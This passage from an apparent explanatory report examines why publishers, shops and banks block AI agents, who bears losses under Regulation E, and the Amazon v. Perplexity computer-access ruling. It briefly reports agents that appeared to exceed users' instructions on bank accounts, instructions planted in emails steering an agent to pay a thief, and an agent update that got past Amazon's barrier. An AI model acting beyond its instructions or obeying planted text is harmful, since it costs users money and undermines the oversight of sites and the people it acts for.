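| SimilarWeb, all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, all visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, browsing by US households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore estimate covers only people, so its similar result suggests that the drop was not just missing bot traffic. But its interval includes zero, so the loss of human readers is uncertain.

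The method assumes that traffic to the two groups would have moved in parallel if nobody had blocked. Zhao and Berman found that the groups followed similar trends before the blocks, and that made-up blocking dates produced no comparable drop. Nineteen of the 24 blocking publishers changed nothing else in their robots.txt files at the time.

The size of the effect, 7% within six weeks, is still surprising. Blocking a training bot cannot change the answers of a model that is already trained, and AI tools sent publishers few visitors in 2023. Zhao and Berman suggest that people saw a blocked publisher's name less often in AI answers and so visited its site less. That could happen through live search, but the effect seems large given that far fewer people used AI tools then.

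The results don't show a lasting loss either. After about 20 weeks, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and publishers ranked below 100th by traffic showed no clear drop. The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. AI answers now reach many more people, so blocking could lose publishers more visits than it did then, or save more by making readers come to the site. Reuters says its 2026 allowlist has not reduced its traffic, but the list still includes Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

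### Charging for access

Some publishers will accept losing readers if blocking makes AI companies pay. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told publishers in January 2026 that no market forms while content is free to take. Cloudflare tried to create such a market in July 2025 by launching Pay Per Crawl so that sites could charge AI companies for crawling them.

Conroy, who works for Cloudflare, now calls crawling a crude measure of value. A company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is therefore experimenting with what it calls Pay Per Use. The search company Ceramic.ai pays participating publishers when their pages appear in its results. You.com, another AI search company, has a scheme that lets an agent buy a single piece of premium content when it needs one. If that worked widely,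 a reader's agent could pay for one article instead of being blocked, but it is still an experiment.

Most of the money so far comes from private licensing deals. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but think licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. Big publishers are better placed to get these deals. Reuters already had a newswire business and licensing deals when it began to block by default. A small site can block too, but an AI company may never approach it to negotiate. Techdirt doubts that even its archive of more than 80,000 articles is worth much to a company that trains on billions of documents.

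Licensing also affects readers, because an operator with enough money can buy access that a small company or a person who builds their own agent can't afford. Publishers have a fair claim to payment, but if exclusive deals became common, people would need several agents to read what one browser shows them today.

### Do agents end up with poorer sources?

McKay and Spina argue that blocking AI crawlers leads AI answers to draw on worse sources. They write that sites carrying misinformation are far less likely to block these crawlers, and in one recent study about one in six sources used by AI search tools was an AI-generated website.

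Neither finding shows that blocking has made answers worse. Low-quality sites might have been just as common among the sources if every newspaper had admitted AI bots. Reputable publishers also differ on blocking. BuzzStream found that the BBC, AP and *The Wall Street Journal* barred every bot it checked, but *The Independent* and Politico admitted them all. A direct test would be to give the same agent the same questions with and without access to the blocked sites, and compare the answers.

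McKay and Spina also predicted in August that up to 30% of the world's top sites would disappear from Google's AI Overviews in September, when Cloudflare's new rules were due to take effect. Cloudflare changed the rules before that could happen.

The damage from a block probably depends on how many other outlets have the same facts. When a government falls, an agent that can't read the BBC can find the news in dozens of other places. But only one paper may have reported on a hospital's maternity ward. If that paper blocks agents, the user's agent has to rely on whatever else mentions the hospital, such as an old press release or a rewritten copy of the paper's story.

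## Why do shops, banks and airlines refuse agents?

A shop or an airline that blocks an agent may lose a sale, whereas a newspaper often loses only a reader who was never going to pay. Several large American companies nevertheless blocked agents in the autumn of 2026, within weeks of Meta's launch of Muse. Those that gave a reason mostly cited security, but some also stood to lose money or customers if agents became popular.

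### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon moved first. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and then blocked the agent. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or who ran it. When Muse tries to shop there, a pop-up now says the agent is not authorised.

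The banks followed in October. On the 13th, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that letting in outside agents was too risky for customers and the bank. A spokesperson quoted in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) described the policy more narrowly. The bank stops agents that log in with a customer's credentials, but it supports open banking, in which a customer authorises the bank to share data with another company.

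Two days later the brokerage Charles Schwab disclosed a similar block. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, called such logins unsafe for clients and the firm. 金融界's *划清界限* (2026) reports that he gave Bloomberg another reason: neither the bank nor the customer controls a third party's agent, and nobody has settled who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk from unvetted agents. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported that some banks were also rewriting their terms of service.

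The table also covers Delta and Yelp. The Verge reported their refusals, and Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes that report at length.

| Company | Became public | What it refuses | Stated reason | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 20 September | Shopping by Muse | Security, privacy, hidden identity | Shopping in person |
| Yelp | Early October | Agents that don't pay for its data | It admits only paying licensees | Agents that pay |
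| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Agents that log in as the customer | Risk to customers and the bank | Data sharing through open banking |
| Charles Schwab | 15 October | Agents that log in as the customer | Safety, unclear liability | Approved connections that can't move money |
| Delta | Mid-October | Booking by agents | None reported | Booking in person |

### Blocks that nobody intended

Some agents fail because they trigger sites' defences against scraping and fraud. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge), adds that if sites tighten these defences, people will also have to prove more often that they are human.

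To a user, an accidental block can look the same as a deliberate one. According to The Verge, some users say their agents no longer work on Cars.com and Amtrak's site, but neither company seems to have announced a policy. A pop-up that refuses agents by name, like Amazon's, is clear evidence of intent, but an endless puzzle or a blank page could be accidental.

An experiment could separate some of the causes. A person could open the site by hand in a browser on a rented computer in a data centre. If the site blocks that person too, it is probably blocking the network address rather than the agent. If the person gets in but an agent on the same computer does not, the site has detected automation, though it may have mistaken the agent for a scraper.

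A Chinese case from a year earlier was just as ambiguous. On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant built into a Nubia phone. The assistant read the screen and tapped through other companies' apps as a person would. Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out, and that some shopping and banking apps had stopped working normally. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered its existing security checks. ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat, and soon restricted the assistant in financial apps and some games.

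Tencent's explanation is plausible, since a phone controlled by software that taps the screen looks much like a hijacked one. But a company that finds it convenient to block agents has little reason to fix a check that does so by accident. If the company learns about the block and leaves it in place, the block can become deliberate.

### Businesses that let agents in

Unlike companies that refuse agents, Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, opened its catalogue of billions of products to every developer in May 2026. Shopifreaks' *Shopify opens Universal Commerce Protocol with Catalog access to every developer* (2026) reports that Shopify enrolled merchants automatically. Merchants can withdraw from individual AI services, but Shopify tells them that each service controls the final ranking and wording of what shoppers see.

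Shopify has also built tools for agents into many of its merchants' stores. An agent can search the catalogue, fill a cart and proceed to checkout within the shopper's own browsing session. Shopify says the tools currently work only in browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Chrome, as part of a trial.

Meta signed up retailers willing to accept Muse, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. By late November, Walmart was letting Muse users shop its Black Friday deals, according to Tom's Guide's *Walmart now lets Meta Muse AI do your Black Friday shopping*. The partnership limits what Meta learns, because Muse can't see a customer's Walmart purchase history, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Meta launched Muse in Britain the same week with eight retail partners, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer and Sainsbury's, according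 to AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026).

Some financial firms also allow agents. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, though the customer must approve each trade and the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals. The American brokerage Robinhood went further, announcing in May that outside agents could trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each one (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

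### Fraud, passwords and server load

Fraud is a real danger, but much of the evidence for it concerns agents used by criminals, not customers. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which criminals allegedly used three open-source agents to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records. Refusing customers' agents would have stopped those agents only where a company couldn't tell the two kinds apart.

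Banks say they often can't tell whether a customer authorized what an agent does. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Mills reported some agents had reached customer accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this. A bank that sees an unexpected transfer doesn't know whether the customer asked for it, the agent misunderstood, or someone planted an instruction in an email.

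The number of attempts seems small. Wurster said in late October that Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. He took this as a sign that few clients want to hand their finances to an agent. The number may also be low because Muse was then about a month old, people tend to stop trying something that fails, and Schwab can count only the agents it recognises.

The objection to shared passwords is stronger, because a password can't restrict an agent to certain parts of an account or certain actions, and banks often forbid customers to share theirs. Meta replies that it keeps passwords in secure storage where Muse's model never sees them. This makes it harder for an attacker to trick the model into revealing a password, but it doesn't narrow the agent's access.

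However, this is a reason to give agents narrower access rather than block them. JPMorgan and Schwab both do so to some extent. Muse connects to bank accounts through Plaid, which passes on financial data with the customer's consent, so a JPMorgan customer may still be able to ask Muse about a balance. In the headphone errand, the agent could check that the money was there but could not move any from savings.

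Server load explains little about why these companies refuse agents. As on news sites, most AI traffic comes from crawlers rather than from agents that people supervise, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre. Fifty logins a week cost a brokerage almost nothing. No company in the table is reported to have given load as its reason.

### Who pays when an agent moves money wrongly?

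Wurster's point about liability is partly a question of law. In the United States, Regulation E, the main rule for payments from consumers' bank accounts, limits what a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer. Someone whose debit card is stolen loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of finding out, and at most $500 if they take longer. If they don't report an unauthorised transfer shown on a bank statement within 60 days, the limit no longer applies to later transfers.

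The protection depends on what counts as unauthorised. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody else starts without actual authority and that brings the customer no benefit. But if the customer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. In the official commentary's example, a relative or colleague goes beyond what the customer allowed, and the customer bears the whole loss.

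Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a bank account and asks it to pay a $90 bill, and the agent pays $900 to the wrong company. If a court treated the agent's operator like the relative in the commentary, the customer would lose $900 instead of $50.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the password and moves money | The bank, apart from the customer's capped share |
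| The customer gives an agent the password, and it pays the wrong company | The customer |
| The agent makes another payment after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting it | The bank |
| Planted text makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled |

The second row relies on an analogy, because a "person" in Regulation E can be a company but not software. The argument would therefore be about whether the customer gave the password to the operator. The last row is even harder. Under the commentary, customers keep their protection if someone obtains their means of access through fraud or robbery, but here the thief never had the password. The customer would argue that the thief started the transfer, and the bank would argue that the customer's own agent did.

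A customer might recover the money from the operator under its contract or general law, but Regulation E doesn't guarantee that. The regulation also generally doesn't cover securities trades, which are much of Schwab's business.

This makes the liability argument a better reason to protect customers than to protect banks. In the simplest case the customer pays for the loss, and may not know this beforehand. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) relays a post in which Dimon gives a similar warning. Banks still face some risk, because the law requires them to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If an agent logs in exactly as its owner would, the bank may struggle to show which of them acted.

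### Advertising and the customer relationship

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue. Selling an advert costs less than storing and delivering a parcel, so advertising's share of profit is probably higher. Amazon has not said that it blocked Muse to protect this revenue, but Forbes suggested that reason, and it fits an argument researchers had already made.

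*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a superplatform as the main gateway through which people reach other businesses' information or services, such as Google for search or Amazon for shopping. Such a company needs people to look at its pages so that it can decide what they see, sell the best positions, and learn from what they choose.

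When an agent looks at pages for users, its operator can filter and rank the results and collect data on what users choose. Lin and colleagues expect advertisers to start paying the operator instead of the superplatform for a good position.

Lin and colleagues consider three ways for a superplatform to respond to agents. It can build its own agent, but an agent confined to one company's services can't book a ride that depends on a flight and a hotel booked elsewhere. It can charge for its programming interfaces or close them, but some agents don't need them because they click through ordinary pages as a person would. Or it could sabotage agents by designing pages that confuse them without troubling people, so that an agent scrolls pointlessly or picks a promoted product. Lin and colleagues predict such tactics, without endorsing them, and cite an experiment in which pop-up windows sharply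 reduced agents' success.

The last step goes further than the evidence from 2026. Lin and colleagues assume that superplatforms can't easily detect agents that use ordinary pages, but Amazon detected Muse and openly told it to leave. A company that can detect and openly refuse agents has less need to sabotage them, although agents that run in the user's own browser may be harder to detect.

The word "compelled" is also too strong, because refusing an agent can cost a sale. Suppose a shop makes a profit *m* on each sale, plus *a* in advertising income when the customer browses in person. If the shop refuses agents, a share *r* of their users come in person and buy anyway. Refusal pays only if

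*r*(*m* + *a*) > *m*.

With *m* = $4 and *a* = $1, refusing agents earns more than admitting them only if *r* is above 0.8. If 90% of the users would come to the shop anyway, refusing their agents earns an average of $4.50 per user, against $4 for admitting them. If only 30% would come, refusing earns $1.50. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out fraud and future sales, but it shows why a shop that customers visit out of habit might refuse agents while a little-known one welcomes them. Meta gives the little-known shop's reason for admitting agents when it says that turning away an agent turns away the customer behind it.

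Lin and colleagues' argument fits Walmart less well, because Walmart is also very large and sells adverts, yet it admits Muse. One explanation is that Walmart hopes to win customers from Amazon while Amazon refuses agents. If so, Walmart may become less open to agents once they have no alternative.

Banks can also lose contact with their customers, though they don't sell rankings the way Amazon does. Someone who asks Muse where to put their savings may never see their own bank's offer. Cohen reports that investors' fear of Muse sent shares in two financial firms, Schwab and LPL, down more than 6% in one trading session.

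### Security or competition?

A company can be right that outside agents are risky and also want to keep out competitors, so its own explanation is weak evidence of its motive. How it treats different agents is better evidence. If a bank let its own assistant move money after a single tap but refused an outside agent with equal safeguards, competition would be the more likely motive. Schwab offers retail clients its own assistant, Charley, and is building approved connections for outside models. Some clients already trade through AI models, but Schwab doesn't let those models move money. To judge Schwab's motive this way, we would need to know whether Charley faces the same limit.

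Another test is whether the company lets an agent in once the agent fixes the stated problem. Amazon objected that Muse hid its identity, and an agent can now prove who runs it by signing its requests. But Amazon had also asked Meta to leave Amazon's store out of Muse, and its spokesman said that shopping agents should respect a business's decision not to take part. Signed requests wouldn't change that decision and would help Amazon enforce it. Amazon isn't against agents in general, since in April it joined the council of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents. It seems to want to choose which agents it deals with and on what terms.

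What a block covers also helps show why a company imposed it. JPMorgan refuses shared passwords but allows data sharing, and Schwab's approved connections can't move money. Both banks restrict roughly the things that are dangerous, which supports their account of their motives. Yelp requires payment, which doesn't make an agent any safer. Its interest in charging for reviews it has collected is legitimate but commercial. Delta's motives can't be judged without a stated reason.

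The most direct evidence would come from comparing customers' losses. Robinhood and Schwab have made nearly opposite choices about similar accounts. If Robinhood's customers lost no more to mistaken or fraudulent transactions than Schwab's, Schwab's caution would be harder to defend. However, people who connect an agent to a brokerage account may take more risks anyway, which could skew the comparison.

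### Five shops again

The user in the headphone errand doesn't much care about motives. The agent either reads the price or fails to. Suppose each of the five shops admits it with probability 0.8, and the shops decide independently. The chance that all five do so is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three.

| Shops the agent can read | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five | 33% |
| Four | 41% |
| Three | 20% |
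| Two or fewer | 6% |

For a nine-in-ten chance of a full comparison, each shop would have to admit the agent about 98% of the time.

The 0.8 is an assumption, and real shops don't decide independently. If all five used one security firm that either recognised the agent or didn't, the agent would read every shop 80% of the time and none of them the other 20%. The user would notice a total failure, which is harder to miss than a partial one. Whether or not the shops decide independently, the agent can't read the cheapest one 20% of the time, and unless it lists the shops it couldn't read, the user has no reason to check them by hand.

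## May a website refuse an agent that its user has authorised?

A technical block lasts only until an agent's operator finds a way around it, so some platforms also want a legal way to keep agents out. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the assistant in the Comet browser. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity won because the judges thought that its users, not the company, were accessing Amazon's computers. But they did not order Amazon to let the assistant in, and Amazon has other legal grounds for keeping it out.

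### How the dispute reached court

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's version of events from its complaint. Amazon told Perplexity that AI agents had to act openly in its store and that Comet's agents could not operate there. A Perplexity executive replied that Comet was not "agentic", although Perplexity marketed it that way. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it.

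In a cease-and-desist letter sent on 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet gave customers a worse service, for example by not letting them add a product to a delivery already on its way. It also objected that Perplexity claimed broad rights in its terms to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe.

Amazon sued Perplexity days later, seeking damages and an order to keep the assistant out. The complaint, excerpted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), describes Perplexity as an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Customer Experience Dive reported Perplexity's response that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor".

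On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted by Courthouse News). Perplexity said the order would make it lose its lead in AI shopping. Chesney thought Amazon had more to lose, since people could still use Perplexity's Comet browser on other sites. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, she also told Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained through its assistant.

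She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit put the ban on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* dates the stay pending appeal to 30 March, so the 17 March pause may have been a shorter one.

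### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to prove five things, which Cooley lists:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It had no authorisation, or went beyond what it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a "protected" one, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

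Amazon's claim fails unless it proves every one of these. Chesney's order depended on the second, and on whose permission counts. The appeals court considered only the first, so it didn't decide whether a customer's permission is enough.

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes the court's reasoning in an opinion by Judge Milan D. Smith Jr. He began with the word "access", which the Supreme Court has defined as entering a computer system or a particular part of it, such as a folder or database. He then asked who had entered. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies but not software. Smith called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The remaining candidates for who had entered were the user and Perplexity.

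Smith chose between them by looking at how requests travel. Perplexity's servers see screenshots and help steer the browser, but the user's computer makes every request to Amazon. Smith held that Perplexity's part doesn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties as well as allowing lawsuits. On Amazon's reading, ordinary Comet users might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access, and Smith doubted that Congress had intended that.

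The most important fact in this argument is that the user's own computer communicated with Amazon, which distinguished the user's access from access by Perplexity. Calling the assistant a tool means that the assistant itself can't have broken the law, but it doesn't settle whether the user or Perplexity accessed Amazon, because companies use tools too.

The court was also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm. The judges expected customers to blame the assistant they had chosen if Comet picked a poor product. They added that banning the assistant would reduce shoppers' choice and hold back a new technology without good reason.

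Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason, but this part of the ruling is easier to question. California defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and the law also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed. Amazon could argue that Perplexity causes the input, because Perplexity's instructions help determine what the browser sends to Amazon. The court held that the user was still the person accessing Amazon or causing the access.

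Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply one of the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

### The earlier cases

The precedent that helps platforms most is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company used logins volunteered by its users to reach their Facebook accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says that the Ninth Circuit let Facebook revoke the company's access despite the users' consent, and treated continued access after a cease-and-desist letter as unauthorised. Smith distinguished the case because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and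 because the judges in that case had mostly discussed authorisation and assumed there was access.

Two later rulings narrowed the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see information doesn't break it merely by using that information for an improper purpose. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying publicly available data from a website does not count as access "without authorisation".

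IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that *Van Buren* should have defeated Amazon's claims anyway, because the CFAA was not designed to enforce contractual rules. This argument is persuasive when applied to Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves, but less so when applied to the technical barrier of August 2025, because Ropes & Gray read *Van Buren* as giving the most protection to data behind technical gates. The Ninth Circuit did not settle whether a barrier aimed at a customer's agent rather than the customer is such a gate.

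### Does the ruling cover cloud-hosted agents?

Suppose a user asks for headphones. With Comet, the user's laptop requests Amazon's search page. Perplexity's servers receive a screenshot and instruct the browser to click the second result, and the laptop requests that page. With a cloud-hosted agent such as Muse, the user asks for the same thing, but the operator's computer requests both pages from Amazon.

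According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the oral argument that a user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. The comparison fits Muse better than Comet, because Comet keeps the logged-in session in the user's browser, whereas a cloud-hosted agent such as Muse needs the login, or a session opened with it, on the operator's machine.

The table applies the existing cases to four situations. Only the first resembles the facts the court considered, and the other answers are inferences.

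| What the agent does | Computer that contacts the shop | Operator's likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's assistant shops in the user's account | The user's | Probably not liable, because the user is the one accessing the shop |
| A cloud-hosted agent reads a public price | The operator's | Probably not liable, because of *hiQ* |
| A cloud-hosted agent logs in with the user's consent, and the shop hasn't objected | The operator's | Unsettled, though the user's consent may be enough |
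| The same agent logs in after the shop has told the operator to stop | The operator's | At serious risk, because of *Power Ventures* |

Operators of cloud-hosted agents could reply that the user is the one who accesses the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, points to *Cablevision*, a copyright case about a company that offered video recording as a service. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. A court could apply the same reasoning to a person who sends an agent to a shop. But Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As he remembers the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but the company relayed their requests through its own network addresses. He thinks courts will now look closely at how much an operator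 does for its users, without a clear line for how much is too much.

The Ninth Circuit limited its decision to Comet's dealings with Amazon, on the evidence it had, and said it was not setting up a new legal regime for agents. Its rulings bind federal courts only in the western states, and this one was an early judgement of who would probably win the case.

If the distinction holds, operators have a legal reason to run agents on the user's own device, though that isn't always better for the user. A cloud-hosted agent can keep working while the user's laptop is closed. An agent on the laptop doesn't necessarily keep account pages private either, since Comet sends screenshots of them to Perplexity.

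### What a platform can still do

If Amazon recognised Comet's assistant and showed it an error page, the August ruling would give the user no claim against Amazon. The court decided that Perplexity had probably not broken two anti-hacking laws, not that Amazon must serve Perplexity's assistant. A right to be served would have to come from elsewhere, such as the bills now before legislators.

Amazon can therefore still use technical blocking, as it did against Muse in September. The ruling makes blocking less reliable in one respect, because Amazon's claim failed even though Perplexity allegedly evaded the 2025 barrier.

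Amazon can also enforce its terms of service, and the court said in a footnote that its decision didn't affect this. In *hiQ*, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, even though hiQ had earlier won on the CFAA. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms itself, whereas Amazon's customers don't agree to terms on Perplexity's behalf when they open an account. The pop-up Amazon shows to Muse's users refers to the conditions that "our customers have agreed" to. Such conditions are therefore easiest to enforce against customers, but few shops would want to sue one over a pair of headphones. Suspending or closing the customer's account is cheaper, and could be a heavy penalty for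 someone who keeps years of orders and digital purchases there.

To reach the operator, a platform could try to show that the operator also accepted the terms, or that it induced customers to break them. Amazon is already taking its case in this direction. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Evidence that those servers contacted Amazon directly would undercut the main factual basis of the August ruling and could revive the CFAA claim. The district court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by early December.

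Other claims look weaker against an agent running a single errand:

- **Trespass to chattels**, or interference with someone's property, can apply to computers. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) the California Supreme Court required damage to the computer system or impairment of its working, and one agent buying headphones puts about as much strain on a shop as a person does.
- **California's computer-access law** probably fails wherever the CFAA fails because the user made the access, but it could still reach an operator whose own servers contact the site.
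- **Trademark law** protects names and logos. It might help if an operator falsely suggested that a shop had endorsed its agent, but not against the visit itself.
- **Unfair competition** claims under state law are also possible, according to Ropes & Gray.

European law may also allow a website to refuse agents through its terms of use. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had collected flight data from Ryanair's website, whose terms prohibited this. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law did not stop Ryanair from restricting such use by contract, even if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protected the data. The case is only a partial guide because it involved a company collecting data for its own service, not an agent sent by one traveller.

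### Are users at risk themselves?

If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might sue the user under the CFAA instead, a possibility Goldman raises and doesn't rule out. The court's reasoning makes such a suit unlikely, since the judges rejected Amazon's reading partly to avoid exposing users to criminal liability. Customers also have permission to enter their own accounts, and *Van Buren* makes it harder to argue that they violate the CFAA by breaking a rule about how they do so.

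The contractual risk is more realistic. Goldman worries that sites will respond to the ruling by adding restrictions to their terms, and people may break rules they have never read. A user who sends an agent to compare prices at 20 shops would have 20 sets of terms to check. The agent could read them, but that helps only if it reports the restrictions it finds and the user is willing to skip the shops that impose them.

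### The best arguments on each side

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says work openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair in that Perplexity and Meta also run commercial services for many customers at once. It is weaker from the customer's side, because an agent buying one pair of headphones for its user also resembles a friend sent to collect a takeaway, who doesn't need the restaurant's consent.

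Amazon's other strong argument is that Perplexity can control much of what Comet does. After a user's first request, Perplexity's servers can choose many of the clicks that follow. The company described Comet's users as intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon also said that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences". Newspapers have a similar interest in deciding who reads their sites, and the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

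In filings quoted by MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity replied that when someone visits Amazon in Safari, nobody thinks that Apple, which makes the browser, has accessed Amazon. The comparison explains well which computer makes the request, but it leaves out what makes Comet an agent, because Apple's servers don't choose what Safari clicks next. Perplexity also argued that customers can authorise an agent to see their own account information. The court didn't need to decide that argument, and operators of cloud-hosted agents may need it more than Perplexity did.

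Digital-rights groups worried mainly about how far the CFAA could reach. EFF, which advises software developers on legal risk, says that large companies too often use it to bully newcomers who build useful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that journalists and researchers study platforms with browser extensions and other tools that volunteers allow into their accounts. On Amazon's reading of the law, a platform that disliked the research could object to the tool and then accuse its makers of hacking. This is a good reason to read a criminal law narrowly, but doing so would not stop the platform from closing the volunteers' accounts.

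## Can the company that runs an agent filter what its user sees?

Even if every website admitted an agent, the agent's operator could still keep things from the user. A search engine returns a page of results, so the user can see there were other options. An agent often returns a single answer or buys a single product, and the user may never learn what it left out. Few people check. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). One in five Britons now use AI to access news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom described in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

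An agent on the headphone errand could leave out a cheaper sixth shop for several reasons. The operator's search supplier may not list the shop. The operator may prefer better-known shops, or another shop may pay it a commission. Or the model may have made a mistake. The user gets the same answer in every case, but all except the last are filtering, because the omission follows from a choice by the operator or one of its suppliers.

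### Suppliers and partners

The operator chooses where its agent looks. Because search indexes differ and many publishers admit only some operators' bots, two agents can look for the same story and find different pages. An operator could also rank publishers that have licensing deals with it above those that don't. A user would find that hard to notice, but no one has demonstrated here that it happens.

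In shopping, the operator's partners do some of the filtering. According to *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026), Walmart decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. Even if Muse served its user perfectly, it could only pick the best item on Walmart's list.

ChatGPT gets much of its product data from merchants and other companies. Shopify shops are included automatically, and others can apply to send their data directly. TechInformed reports that OpenAI tells merchants that more complete data improves their ranking. A small shop with a badly kept catalogue could therefore rank below a rival even though nobody paid for the position.

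### Muse's shopping instructions

The most detailed evidence of an operator's own filtering is a file of shopping instructions for Muse, which the marketing company Profound says it found in Muse's system files on 25 September 2026. Rijo (2026) describes the contents in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*. Muse should first try to save the shopper money. It should then drop products that don't match the request, don't look high quality or fall outside the normal price range for their type. The top five results have to come from well-known merchants or websites. Muse should also favour brands that sell directly over resellers.

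The price rule removes unusually cheap listings as well as unusually expensive ones. This probably protects shoppers from some fakes and scams, but it may also hide a new brand that charges less to attract its first customers.

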